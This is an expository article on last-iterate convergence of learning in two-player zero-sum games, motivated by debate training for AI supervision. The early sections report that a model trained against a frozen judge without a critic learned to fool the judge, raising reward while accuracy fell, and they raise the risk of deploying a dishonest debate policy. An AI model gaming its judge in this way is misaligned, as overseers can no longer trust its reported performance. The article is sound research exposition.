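# Last-iterate convergence in zero-sum games learned from sampled outcomes

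## The task: train two opponents on sampled outcomes and deploy the final policy

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what the other loses. Computer programs can learn such a game through self-play, in which they play each other many times and adjust after each round. Leading programs for Go and poker were developed this way. In classical theory, if both learners follow one of many standard algorithms, the average of all the policies they used approaches an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. The policies in use when training stops may still be far from equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the current policy itself approaches equilibrium, and it matters to anyone who plans to keep only the final policy.

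AI debate is such a case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise models on questions too hard for a human to judge unaided. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a judge names the winner. Each agent trains to maximize its probability of winning. After training, the developer needs only the answering step, without an opponent or judge. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would find approximate equilibria and stay near them. If it did not, they wrote, agents could learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to a dishonest fluctuation. A developer who stopped training during that fluctuation would deploy a dishonest policy.

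In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both roles in a debate about mathematics problems. As "Alice" it wrote a solution, and as "Bob" it read the solution and wrote a critique of limited length. The judge, a weaker model with frozen weights, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes in her favour, Bob's was one minus that fraction, and both roles updated the same weights. Training against the same judge without a critic taught the model to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. With the critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked about two percentage points higher and stayed near its peak for many steps. Kenton and colleagues consider that persistence the more useful finding.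 On tasks without an answer key, developers can't measure accuracy to pick the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), so they have to deploy whatever policy training converges to.

Debate training only partly fits the theory of zero-sum games. The rewards in each debate sum to one, which is equivalent to summing to zero because adding a constant to a player's payoff changes none of its incentives. (Penalties for overlong critiques and malformed outputs upset the balance a little, because only the offender loses reward.) Each role also learns from sampled outcomes, since it gets a score only for the text it wrote. But Bob moves after reading Alice's solution, whereas the basic theory has both players choose at once. The possible "actions" are whole texts, far too many to list. The two roles also share weights, while most of the theory concerns separate learners who cannot see each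 other's moves. So the basic theorems do not cover this debater. They cover a much simpler game, in which one can define "near equilibrium" exactly and count the rounds needed to get there.

### The matrix game and the exploitability gap

In a matrix game each player has $d$ actions. The minimizing player picks an action $a$ and the maximizing player simultaneously picks an action $b$. The minimizing player suffers a loss between 0 and 1 with expected value $L(a,b)$, and the maximizing player gains the same amount. A policy, or mixed strategy, is a probability distribution over a player's actions. Write $\mu$ for the minimizing player's policy, $\nu$ for the maximizing player's, and

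$$L(\mu,\nu)=\sum_{a,b}\mu(a)\,\nu(b)\,L(a,b)$$

for the expected loss when both draw their actions independently. A pair $(\mu^\star,\nu^\star)$ is an equilibrium if $L(\mu^\star,\nu)\le L(\mu^\star,\nu^\star)\le L(\mu,\nu^\star)$ for every $\mu$ and $\nu$. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game has one.

The exploitability gap, which many papers call the duality gap, measures how far a pair is from equilibrium:

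$$\mathrm{EG}(\mu,\nu)=\max_{\nu'}L(\mu,\nu')-\min_{\mu'}L(\mu',\nu).$$

Adding and subtracting $L(\mu,\nu)$ splits this into two terms. One is how much the maximizing player could raise $L$ by switching to a best response, and the other is how much the minimizing player could lower it by doing the same. Neither term can be negative, and both are zero exactly when $(\mu,\nu)$ is an equilibrium.

In a game with two actions per player, the loss is 1 when the players choose the same-numbered action and 0 otherwise, so the loss matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The minimizing player uses $\mu=(0.6,0.4)$ and the maximizing player uses $\nu=(0.5,0.5)$. Against $\mu$, the maximizing player earns 0.6 from its first action and 0.4 from its second, so its best response earns 0.6. Against $\nu$, both of the minimizing player's actions lose 0.5. The gap is $0.6-0.5=0.1$. The pair's expected loss is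 0.5, the same as at equilibrium, so the score between these two players does not show that the minimizing player is exploitable.

The same problem arises with real debaters. The win rate between Alice and Bob could stay steady while both policies keep shifting together, so Kenton and colleagues also played checkpoints against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The win rates became fairly stable after about 40% of the training steps, with no clear cycling. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a small gap would be, because the gap is measured against the best possible opponent and these matches tested only the opponents that training happened to produce.

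### Why the average policy works

A player's regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action in hindsight. For the maximizing player, who wants $L$ to be large, the signs turn round:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\min}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(\mu_t,\nu_t)-\min_{\mu}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(\mu,\nu_t),$$

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\max}(T)=\max_{\nu}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(\mu_t,\nu)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(\mu_t,\nu_t).$$

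(Allowing a fixed policy in place of a fixed action makes no difference, because the loss is linear and some single action always attains the optimum.) Now add the two lines. The losses the players actually incurred cancel, since one player's loss is the other's gain. Let $\bar\mu_T$ and $\bar\nu_T$ be the averages of the policies played. By linearity $\sum_t L(\mu_t,\nu)=T\,L(\bar\mu_T,\nu)$, and likewise for the other sum, so

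$$\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_{\min}(T)+\mathrm{Reg}_{\max}(T)}{T}=\max_{\nu}L(\bar\mu_T,\nu)-\min_{\mu}L(\mu,\bar\nu_T)=\mathrm{EG}(\bar\mu_T,\bar\nu_T).$$

The result goes back to Freund and Schapire (1999), and *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends it to zero-sum games among many players on a network. It requires few assumptions. Standard algorithms keep regret on the order of $\sqrt T$ against any opponent, so if both players run one, the gap of the average policies shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$.

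But the proof does not constrain any single $\mu_t$. In the two-action game above, suppose the players repeat a four-round cycle, choosing the action pairs (1,1), (2,1), (2,2) and (1,2) with certainty. Over a full cycle each player uses each action half the time, both regrets are zero, and the average policies form an exact equilibrium. Yet in every round each player is perfectly predictable and the gap is 1, its largest possible value. Ordinary self-play often cycles in roughly this way.

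### Learning from one payoff at a time

In each round under bandit feedback, the players choose policies $\mu_t$ and $\nu_t$ based on what they have seen so far and draw actions $a_t$ and $b_t$ from those policies. Both then observe a random loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 whose mean is $L(a_t,b_t)$. The minimizing player knows $a_t$ and $\ell_t$, but not $b_t$, $\nu_t$, or the losses its other actions would have produced. In the easier setting of payoff-vector feedback, it would learn $L(a,\nu_t)$ for every action $a$, and many learning algorithms need that whole vector for their update.

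A player with bandit feedback can build a substitute for the vector, the importance-weighted estimate:

$$\hat\ell_t(a)=\frac{\ell_t}{\mu_t(a)}\ \text{ if } a=a_t,\qquad \hat\ell_t(a)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The maximizing player does the same with $1-\ell_t$ and $\nu_t$. Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the player did not try the action. Given the past, the player picks $a$ with probability $\mu_t(a)$, so as long as that probability is positive,

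$$\mathbb E_t[\hat\ell_t(a)]=\mu_t(a)\cdot\frac{L(a,\nu_t)}{\mu_t(a)}=L(a,\nu_t),$$

and the estimate is right on average. Its square has mean

$$\mathbb E_t[\hat\ell_t(a)^2]=\mu_t(a)\cdot\frac{\mathbb E_t[\ell_t^2\mid a_t=a]}{\mu_t(a)^2}=\frac{\mathbb E_t[\ell_t^2\mid a_t=a]}{\mu_t(a)}.$$

The variance is this quantity minus $L(a,\nu_t)^2$. The subtracted term is at most 1, so the variance grows as one over the action's probability. Suppose the loss of some action is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the player uses the action half the time, the variance of the estimate is 0.75. If the player uses it one time in a hundred, the variance is 49.75, because the estimate is 100 in one round out of 200 on average and 0 in the rest.

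Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, point out that this variance has no bound unless the action's loss is certain to be zero. At many equilibria, some actions have probability zero. A player whose current policy approaches such an equilibrium must use those actions more and more rarely, so its information about them gets worse as its play improves. One common remedy adds a small constant to the denominator, which caps the estimate but also biases it. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, warn that this bias may slow convergence.

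### What "uncoupled" allows

Learning is uncoupled if each player updates from its own actions and payoffs, without communicating and without seeing the opponent's actions or policy. Uncoupled learning is most appealing in large games, where coordination is hard to enforce and nobody has the full payoff table. The definition has proved awkward to make precise.

The problem becomes trivial if the definition rules out too little. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim (2011), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Algorithms for Zero-Sum Games*, describe three ways this can happen. Players who know the loss matrix can each compute an equilibrium in private and play it forever. Players with unlimited memory can reconstruct the matrix in the early rounds and then do the same. Limiting how many values players may store does not help if they can encode the whole history in the digits of one number, a trick they call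 "funny bit arithmetic". Their "strongly uncoupled" players therefore start without knowing the matrix or the opponent's number of actions, and may store only a constant number of payoff vectors, policies and counters. These players do see a payoff vector each round, so the definition restricts knowledge and memory more than feedback. Knowing the opponent's number of actions can help, since Tsuchiya (2026), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, proves smaller regret bounds for a standard learning rule when the players know it.

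Bandit feedback gives the players another way to communicate, because a player's loss depends on the opponent's action. In the two-action game above, a minimizing player who repeats its first action sees a loss of 1 whenever the opponent plays its first action and 0 whenever the opponent plays its second. The opponent could therefore encode a message in its choice of actions. Fiegel and colleagues (2025) admit that they cannot exclude such signalling and call their definition "a bit informal". For their impossibility theorem, they instead make the precise assumption that nobody ever observes the maximizing player's sampled actions.

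It is also unclear whether players who share randomness count as uncoupled. In one algorithm from the same paper, both players draw a common random number before play begins, so that they explore in the same rounds and play their best current estimates in the others. They exchange nothing afterwards, and the impossibility theorem covers the algorithm. But its inventors say the players are not truly uncoupled in the usual sense, and Cai, Luo and colleagues count shared randomness as coordination that uncoupled learning should avoid. Two results for "uncoupled" players may therefore rest on different assumptions.

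### Kinds of convergence and kinds of bound

Papers on the subject use at least five notions of convergence, all of them measured by the exploitability gap.

| Notion | What must approach zero |
|---|---|
| Average-iterate | $\mathrm{EG}(\bar\mu_t,\bar\nu_t)$, the gap of the averaged policies |
| Best-iterate | $\min_{s\le t}\mathrm{EG}(\mu_s,\nu_s)$, the smallest gap so far |
| Random-iterate | $\frac1t\sum_{s\le t}\mathrm{EG}(\mu_s,\nu_s)$, the mean gap over all rounds |
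| Last-iterate | $\mathrm{EG}(\mu_t,\nu_t)$, the gap of the current policies |
| Output | $\mathrm{EG}(\hat\mu_t,\hat\nu_t)$, the gap of policies the algorithm can name at round $t$ but need not play |

Last-iterate convergence implies random-iterate convergence, which implies both best-iterate and average-iterate convergence. The four-round cycle shows that average-iterate convergence implies none of the others in the table except output convergence, since the average can be the output. The mean gap over all rounds equals the players' combined dynamic regret divided by the number of rounds. Dynamic regret compares a player with the best action in each round instead of the best fixed action overall.

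*On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) shows how widely these guarantees can differ for optimistic multiplicative weights, a popular algorithm. The results cover games with two actions per player and an equilibrium that uses both actions. They concern uniform rates, which are bounds that hold with the same constants for every game of a given size. The best policy so far comes within order $T^{-1/6}$ of equilibrium, while the mean gap can shrink as slowly as $1/\log T$. The last policy eventually converges, but it has no uniform rate because convergence can take arbitrarily long, depending on the game. To use the best-iterate result, a developer would have to find the good checkpoint, and computing a checkpoint's gap requires finding the best responses to it. When the payoffs are unknown, that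 takes a good deal of extra play.

Guarantees also differ in whether they hold at every round (anytime) or only at a horizon $T$ fixed in advance. Cai, Luo and colleagues show that one can meet a fixed-horizon guarantee by running any low-regret algorithm for $T-1$ rounds and playing the average policy in round $T$. The last policy is then close to equilibrium, but the earlier ones need not be. An anytime guarantee rules out this construction. Less contrived methods can also have weak guarantees before round $T$. Fiegel and colleagues (2025) tune one of their algorithms to a known $T$, and its bound at an earlier round $t$ is of order $T^{1/4}/t^{1/2}$. Ignoring constants, a run of 100 million rounds ends with a bound of 0.01, but for the first 10,000 rounds the bound is no better than 1 and so guarantees nothing.

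Because the players learn from random samples, the gap in any given round is itself random, and a bound can limit its expectation, its mean square, or the value it stays below with high probability. These can differ widely. Suppose that in some round a learner plays an exploratory policy with gap 1 with probability 0.01, and an exact equilibrium otherwise. Its expected gap is 0.01, but its root-mean-square gap (the square root of the average squared gap) is 0.1, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. A bound that must hold with probability 99.5% cannot be below 1. High-probability bounds are the most useful when rare bad policies are the concern, especially if they hold for all rounds at once, like the one Fiegel and colleagues (2026) prove. The best achievable rate also depends on the type of bound. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback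 and Opponent Actions*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) report that when players see only their own payoffs, the best rates for the current policy are $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation and $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability, compared with $t^{-1/2}$ for the average policy.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

A developer who freezes the policy after training can tolerate terrible play during training, provided that one good policy exists at the end and the developer can obtain it. In principle, output convergence is enough. But the output of a regret-based method is an average. Averaging tables of probabilities takes little computation, but Fiegel and colleagues (2025) note that it is unclear how to average neural-network policies. The last policy is therefore of interest even for frozen models, though a fixed-horizon guarantee suffices here.

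Guarantees are harder to provide for a policy that keeps learning after deployment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research agent inside an AI company is safe. Debate training must first bring the system to an approximate equilibrium. Training then continues throughout deployment, and the developer must show that the error rate does not drift above a tolerable level. Since there is no final round to tune for, the developer needs an anytime guarantee. Users are also exposed to the policy's exploration. As Hait and colleagues put it, low regret requires good play in most rounds, while last-iterate convergence requires it in every round. An algorithm with the best possible regret can still fail the second requirement because it occasionally tries a bad action to learn more about it.

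The deployment determines how strict the test should be. Buhl and colleagues restrict their sketch to settings where a small number of mistakes can do only a little damage. If each mistake does about the same amount of harm and none is disastrous, a small mean gap over all rounds, which is random-iterate convergence, could be enough for the game-theoretic part of the argument. Where a single bad round could do serious harm, the developer needs an anytime last-iterate bound that holds with high probability, and the gap must already be small on the first day of deployment. How a small gap translates into honest answers is a separate question that depends on the judge and the rules of the debate.

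## Why ordinary self-play circles and how optimistic updates correct it

Standard learning rules can cycle, much like the four-round example above, even when each player sees its full payoff vector every round. To see why in the same two-action game, write the policies as $\mu=(\tfrac12+x,\ \tfrac12-x)$ and $\nu=(\tfrac12+y,\ \tfrac12-y)$, with $x$ and $y$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The expected loss is then $L=\tfrac12+2xy$. Apart from the constants, one player chooses $x$ to minimize $f(x,y)=xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$, and the exploitability gap is $|x|+|y|$.

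### Gradient play spirals away from equilibrium

In gradient play, each player takes a small step in the direction that would have improved its last expected payoff. The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction, so with learning rate $\eta$

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

Squaring both lines and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

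Each step is perpendicular to the line joining the pair to the equilibrium, so it moves the pair around the equilibrium and slightly outward. With $\eta=0.1$, the squared distance to the equilibrium grows by 1% a round. Over 1,000 rounds, this multiplies the squared distance by about 21,000 and the distance by about 145.

A pair that starts 0.01 from equilibrium reaches the edge of the square of allowed probabilities after roughly 800 rounds, and from then on the update has to clip $x$ or $y$ back to $\pm\tfrac12$. Every point on the edge is at least 0.5 from equilibrium, and every step inside the square moves the pair farther from equilibrium, so the distance never falls below 0.5 again.

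Gradient play is one case of mirror descent. Let $g_t(a)=L(a,\nu_t)$ be the minimizing player's payoff vector, and let $D$ be a divergence, a measure of how far one policy is from another. Mirror descent sets

$$\mu_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\mu}\big\{\eta\langle g_t,\mu\rangle+D(\mu,\mu_t)\big\},$$

where $\langle g_t,\mu\rangle$ is the loss that $\mu$ would have had in round $t$. If $D$ is half the squared distance, the result is the gradient step above, with clipping at the edge. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the result is multiplicative weights, which multiplies each action's probability by $e^{-\eta g_t(a)}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

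Changing the divergence does not stop the circling. In the limit of very small steps, gradient play in the example traces a perfect circle. In the same limit, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved more generally that under regularized learning, the family that includes multiplicative weights, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The two players may use different regularizers, and the result extends to zero-sum games on networks. Bailey and Piliouras showed in 2018 that with steps of ordinary size, multiplicative weights drifts away from any equilibrium that uses every action and toward the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) describes this drift as a slow rise in the system's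 "energy", and Cheung and Piliouras derived chaotic behaviour from that rise.

### The optimistic correction

Suppose each player could respond to the opponent's next policy instead of its last one:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_{t+1},\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_{t+1}.$$

This update is gradient play run backwards, so it divides the squared distance by $1+\eta^2$ each round. Players cannot compute it exactly because it depends on policies that have not been chosen yet, but there are two practical ways to approximate it.

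Extragradient, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, takes a trial step, evaluates the payoffs there, then returns to the starting point and uses those payoffs to take the real step. In the example, it multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$. Its drawback is that each update needs two payoff vectors.

The optimistic gradient method, due to Popov in 1980, needs only one. It assumes that the payoffs will change in the next round by as much as they changed in the last. The forecast for $y_{t+1}$ is then $y_t+(y_t-y_{t-1})=2y_t-y_{t-1}$, and similarly for $x$, which gives

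$$x_{t+1}=x_t-2\eta y_t+\eta y_{t-1},\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+2\eta x_t-\eta x_{t-1}.$$

A complex number makes the speed easy to find. Put $z_t=x_t+iy_t$, so that the distance from equilibrium is $|z_t|$. The two updates become one:

$$z_{t+1}=(1+2i\eta)\,z_t-i\eta\,z_{t-1}.$$

Solutions are combinations of powers $r^t$, where $r$ satisfies $r^2-(1+2i\eta)r+i\eta=0$. The discriminant simplifies to $1-4\eta^2$, so for $\eta$ below $\tfrac12$ the roots and the squared modulus of the larger one are

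$$r=\frac{1+2i\eta\pm\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}}{2},\qquad |r_{\max}|^2=\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}}{2}\approx 1-\eta^2.$$

For $\eta=0.1$ the larger root has modulus 0.9949 and the smaller about 0.10, so the smaller root's contribution becomes negligible within a few rounds. After 1,000 rounds the distance is roughly 0.006 of its starting value.

| Update, with $\eta=0.1$ | Squared distance multiplied each round by | Distance after 1,000 rounds, relative to the start |
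|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | 1.0100 | 145 |
| Response to the opponent's next policy | 0.9901 | 0.0069 |
| Extragradient | 0.9901 | 0.0069 |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.9899 | 0.0062 |

The strategies now spiral inward, but slowly. Each round reduces the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 1%, and most of each step still moves around the equilibrium.

The general form, optimistic mirror descent, keeps a second policy $\tilde\mu_t$ in the background:

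$$\tilde\mu_{t+1}=\arg\min_\mu\big\{\eta\langle g_t,\mu\rangle+D(\mu,\tilde\mu_t)\big\},\qquad \mu_{t+1}=\arg\min_\mu\big\{\eta\langle g_t,\mu\rangle+D(\mu,\tilde\mu_{t+1})\big\}.$$

The first line records what happened in round $t$. The second applies the same payoffs again, as a forecast of round $t+1$, and the player uses the resulting policy $\mu_{t+1}$. The next update starts from $\tilde\mu_{t+1}$, which leaves the forecast out, so a wrong forecast does no lasting damage. With squared distance and no clipping, the two lines reduce to the formula in the example. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence they give optimistic multiplicative weights:

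$$\mu_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\eta\Big[\sum_{s=1}^{t}g_s(a)+g_t(a)\Big]\Big).$$

This is ordinary multiplicative weights with the latest payoff vector counted twice.

### Convergence rates with full payoff vectors

When both players use optimism, it already helps the average policy, whose gap falls like $1/T$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$. For the current policy, there are three published rates that seem to contradict each other, and Cai, Luo and colleagues trace their history. Wei and colleagues proved in 2021 that the optimistic gradient method converges linearly, so the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, as in the example. The factor depends on the game. A year later, two groups (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, and Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel) proved a rate of $T^{-1/2}$ for both the optimistic gradient method and extragradient, with constants that hold for every game of a given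 size. Lower bounds from 2020 show that neither method can do better in the worst case. Other methods reach $1/T$.

A small change to the example reconciles the first two. If we multiply the payoff differences by a factor $c$ between 0 and 1, so that $L=\tfrac12+2c\,xy$, the optimistic gradient method removes only a fraction $\eta^2c^2$ of the squared distance each round. Convergence is still linear for every fixed $c$, but with $c=0.01$ and $\eta=0.1$, halving the distance takes about 1.4 million rounds.

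A large distance matters less when stakes are low, because the gap is now $c(|x|+|y|)$. If the pair starts at distance $D_0$, the gap after $T$ rounds is roughly

$$c\,D_0\,e^{-\eta^2c^2T/2}.$$

Games with high stakes converge quickly, and games with very low stakes start with a small gap. The worst case lies in between, at $c=1/(\eta\sqrt T)$, where the gap is about $0.6\,D_0/(\eta\sqrt T)$. So a bound that covers all these games can fall no faster than $T^{-1/2}$, even though each game converges linearly.

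Anchoring removes this worst case. At round $t$, an anchored method first moves the policies about $1/t$ of the way back to where they started, then takes an extragradient or optimistic step. Diakonikolas (2020), Yoon and Ryu (2021) and Cai and Zheng (2023) used this idea, which comes from earlier work in optimization, to obtain a rate of $1/T$. No method that relies only on payoff vectors can have a better worst-case rate. In the example, the pull toward the start and the rotation around the equilibrium balance at a distance of about $D_0/(\eta cT)$. The gap is $c$ times this distance, or about $D_0/(\eta T)$, which does not depend on the stakes.

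That protection slows convergence on an easy game. With full stakes and $\eta=0.1$, the anchored method is still at about a thousandth of its starting distance after 10,000 rounds, while the unanchored optimistic method is below $10^{-21}$. A developer who knows nothing about the game would prefer the anchored guarantee, but its better worst-case rate does not mean it will be faster on a particular game.

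All of these bounds also grow polynomially with the number of actions. The regret of optimistic multiplicative weights grows only logarithmically with that number, but the algorithm's last policy has a problem that can't be seen from its regret.

### Why optimistic multiplicative weights can be arbitrarily slow

Optimistic multiplicative weights does converge. Wei and colleagues even proved a linear rate when the equilibrium is unique, though with a constant that can be arbitrarily bad for games of the same size. Many researchers expected a better analysis to remove that constant. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, proved that none can. Their counterexample has two actions per player and the loss matrix

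$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12+\delta & \tfrac12\\[2pt] 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. At the only equilibrium, the minimizing player uses its first action with probability $1/(1+\delta)$, and the maximizing player uses its first action with probability $1/(2+2\delta)$. For $\delta=0.01$ these are about 0.990 and 0.495.

The trouble is that the maximizing player's second action can beat its first by as much as 1, but its first can beat its second by at most $\delta$. The learning rule chooses policies from total past payoffs, so a lead that the second action builds in a few rounds can take hundreds of rounds to undo. Starting from uniform policies, play goes through three stages.

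At first, the maximizing player's second action has an expected payoff of 0.75 and its first action only 0.255 (again with $\delta=0.01$), so it shifts toward the second. The minimizing player does better against that second action by playing its own first action, so it shifts toward its first action until the probability of playing it passes 0.990.

The maximizing player's first action is now the better one, by at most 0.01 a round. The player needs on the order of $1/(\eta\delta)$ rounds to return to its equilibrium policy. Throughout these rounds, the minimizing player's first action keeps outperforming its second, and for most of them the margin doesn't depend on $\delta$. The first action's lead in total payoff therefore also grows to order $1/(\eta\delta)$.

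When the maximizing player reaches 0.495, both policies look close to equilibrium, but they don't stay there. The minimizing player should start using its second action as soon as the opponent moves past 0.495. But its first action has such a large lead that cancelling that lead takes roughly another $1/(\eta\delta)$ rounds, and meanwhile the maximizing player keeps moving in the same direction. By the end of this stage, the gap exceeds a constant that is the same for every small $\delta$. The policies then follow another, smaller loop.

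The gap is therefore still large after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\delta$, and because $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, no uniform rate is possible. In simulations with $\delta=0.01$, the probability of the minimizing player's second action fell below $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$, and Cai, Kroer and colleagues had to calculate with 1,000 digits of precision. In practice, a player with bandit feedback would never try such an action, so it could not find out that the action had become the better one.

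The optimistic gradient method handles the same game well because it clips. When a step would push a probability above 1, the method sets it to 1 and discards the excess. Once the payoffs turn, the policy can leave the edge almost immediately. This is the "forgetfulness" in the paper's title. The distinction is a fine one, since an algorithm that adds up all past payoffs and only then finds the nearest policy, with the same squared distance, keeps the excess and fails like multiplicative weights. So do versions built on the log-barrier and on a family of regularizers named after Tsallis. (In all of these the regularizer only shapes the update. Adding a regularization term to the game itself is a separate remedy, and it changes where the players converge.)

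A similar pattern had already appeared in poker solvers, which often use regret matching. This method plays each action in proportion to how much the player regrets not having used it. A variant, regret matching-plus, performs far better in practice, although the two have similar regret guarantees. Later work found that regret matching-plus corresponds to gradient descent with clipping, while regret matching corresponds to a method that keeps the whole total without clipping it.

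The theorem covers only fixed learning rates. Cai, Kroer and colleagues conjecture that decreasing rates fail too, because smaller steps would keep the players moving in the wrong direction for longer. In their experiments with an adaptive rate, the loops were smaller but took more rounds. The theorem also does not cover every algorithm related to multiplicative weights. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) mentions a recent linear convergence rate for an extragradient variant in zero-sum games. Placing optimistic multiplicative weights inside an averaging scheme also avoids the problem.

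### What sampling does to optimism

Everything so far assumed exact payoff vectors. Sampling can prevent convergence even when players see more than bandit feedback provides. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, let each player observe the action its opponent drew, though not the policy behind it. Their impossibility theorem makes four assumptions:

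- Each player has two actions, and the game has a single equilibrium, in which both players use both actions. The game need not be zero-sum.
- Each learner has optimal regret, meaning that its regret grows no faster than a constant times $\sqrt t$ against every possible sequence of opponent actions.
- Each learner is "mean-based". Its policy depends only on the round number and on how often the opponent has played each action, and not on the order of those actions or on its own past draws.
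- Each learner is monotonic. In any given round, its probability of playing a given action either never falls or never rises as the opponent's frequency of the first action increases. The direction may differ from round to round.

Under these assumptions, the two policies cannot converge to the equilibrium with probability 1.

The proof relies on how quickly a learner with optimal regret must react to changes in its opponent's play. If the opponent suddenly began to play its first action every time, the learner would have to react within about $\sqrt t$ rounds to keep its regret from growing too large. But an opponent who keeps drawing from its equilibrium policy also produces imbalances of order $\sqrt t$ by chance. A learner that uses only action frequencies cannot distinguish these cases, so it reacts to both.

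Multiplicative weights with learning rate $1/\sqrt t$ shows how large the reaction is. Suppose the minimizing player in the original two-action game is already at equilibrium and picks its action by tossing a fair coin. After 10,000 rounds, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 50. If it is one standard deviation above average, there are 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, which puts one of the maximizing player's actions 100 points ahead. Multiplied by the learning rate of 0.01, that lead makes the action $e$ times as likely as the other, so its probability is 0.73 instead of 0.5. After a million rounds, a one-standard-deviation imbalance gives a lead of 1,000 points, but the learning rate is 0.001, so the probability is again 0.73. In any given late round, the chance of a deviation at least this large in either direction is about 32%, however long the players have trained.

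Optimism does not help, because it gives extra weight to only a fixed number of recent actions while the random imbalance keeps growing. Muthukumar and colleagues prove this for any bounded recency bias and extend the result to common adaptive learning rates. They leave open whether a recency bias that grows with time could work, and note that it might break the regret guarantee. They also conjecture that the monotonicity assumption is unnecessary.

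The theorem doesn't rule out convergence under bandit feedback. Bandit learners are typically not mean-based, because they use importance-weighted estimates that depend on the learner's own draws and probabilities. For developers, the result is a warning about one popular class of algorithms, whose low regret comes from reacting strongly to recent imbalances.

The $xy$ example shows a second difficulty, which does not depend on regret. Suppose the gradients in each round contain independent noise, with variances that sum to $s^2$ across the two players. Each round, the optimistic gradient method removes a fraction of about $\eta^2$ of the squared distance to the equilibrium, while the noise adds about $\eta^2s^2$. These effects balance when the mean squared distance equals $s^2$, which does not depend on the learning rate $\eta$. A smaller learning rate therefore slows learning without bringing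 the final policy any closer to the equilibrium.

Lowering the learning rate over time doesn't help either. If the squares of the learning rates add up to infinity, the mean squared distance still approaches $s^2$. If the squares have a finite sum, the pull toward equilibrium fades before the players reach it. Averages over rounds are affected much less, because errors in different rounds largely cancel.

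Bandit feedback is very noisy by this standard. At the uniform policies, each player's importance-weighted gradient estimate is always $-1$, 0 or 1, although the true value is 0. The estimate's variance is 0.5, so the total for both players is 1. Even the corners of the square of possible policies have a squared distance of only 0.5 from equilibrium, so the noise would scatter the policies across the whole square. The noise is worse closer to the edge, and Fiegel and colleagues (2025) note that the unbounded variance of these estimates can by itself prevent even the average policy from converging.

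One possible fix is to give extragradient a trial step of size $\gamma$ and a much smaller real step of size $\eta$. In the example, each round then removes a fraction of about $2\eta\gamma$ of the squared distance, while the noise still adds about $\eta^2s^2$. These effects now balance when the squared distance is about $\eta s^2/(2\gamma)$, which goes to zero if $\eta$ shrinks faster than $\gamma$. This calculation assumes that the noise has bounded variance and that a second sample is available for every update, so it does not settle the bandit case.

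Published guarantees for noisy payoffs are much weaker than those for exact ones. Cai, Luo and colleagues report that the best rate for the current policy under noisy payoff vectors was $T^{-1/7}$ in 2025, ignoring logarithms, an improvement on $T^{-1/10}$ a year earlier. Fiegel and colleagues (2025) point out that theoretical work on optimistic mirror descent with noise often assumes conditions that matrix games do not meet.

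They ended that paper by asking whether a modified optimistic mirror descent, perhaps with different loss estimates or learning rates, could give anytime guarantees without synchronizing the players. In April 2026 Fiegel and colleagues reached the best possible high-probability rate for bandit feedback with a different method, which adds a log-barrier term to the game. They left open whether an optimistic approach could work for the same problem and whether it would be more efficient in practice.

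The question still appears to be open in October 2026. Hait and colleagues' faster algorithm, published in May, needs to see the opponent's actions and repeatedly solves an estimated game with a log-barrier. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (October 2026) associates optimistic and extragradient methods with full payoff vectors and describes other approaches for players who see only their own payoffs.

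## Adding regularization so that the current policy converges

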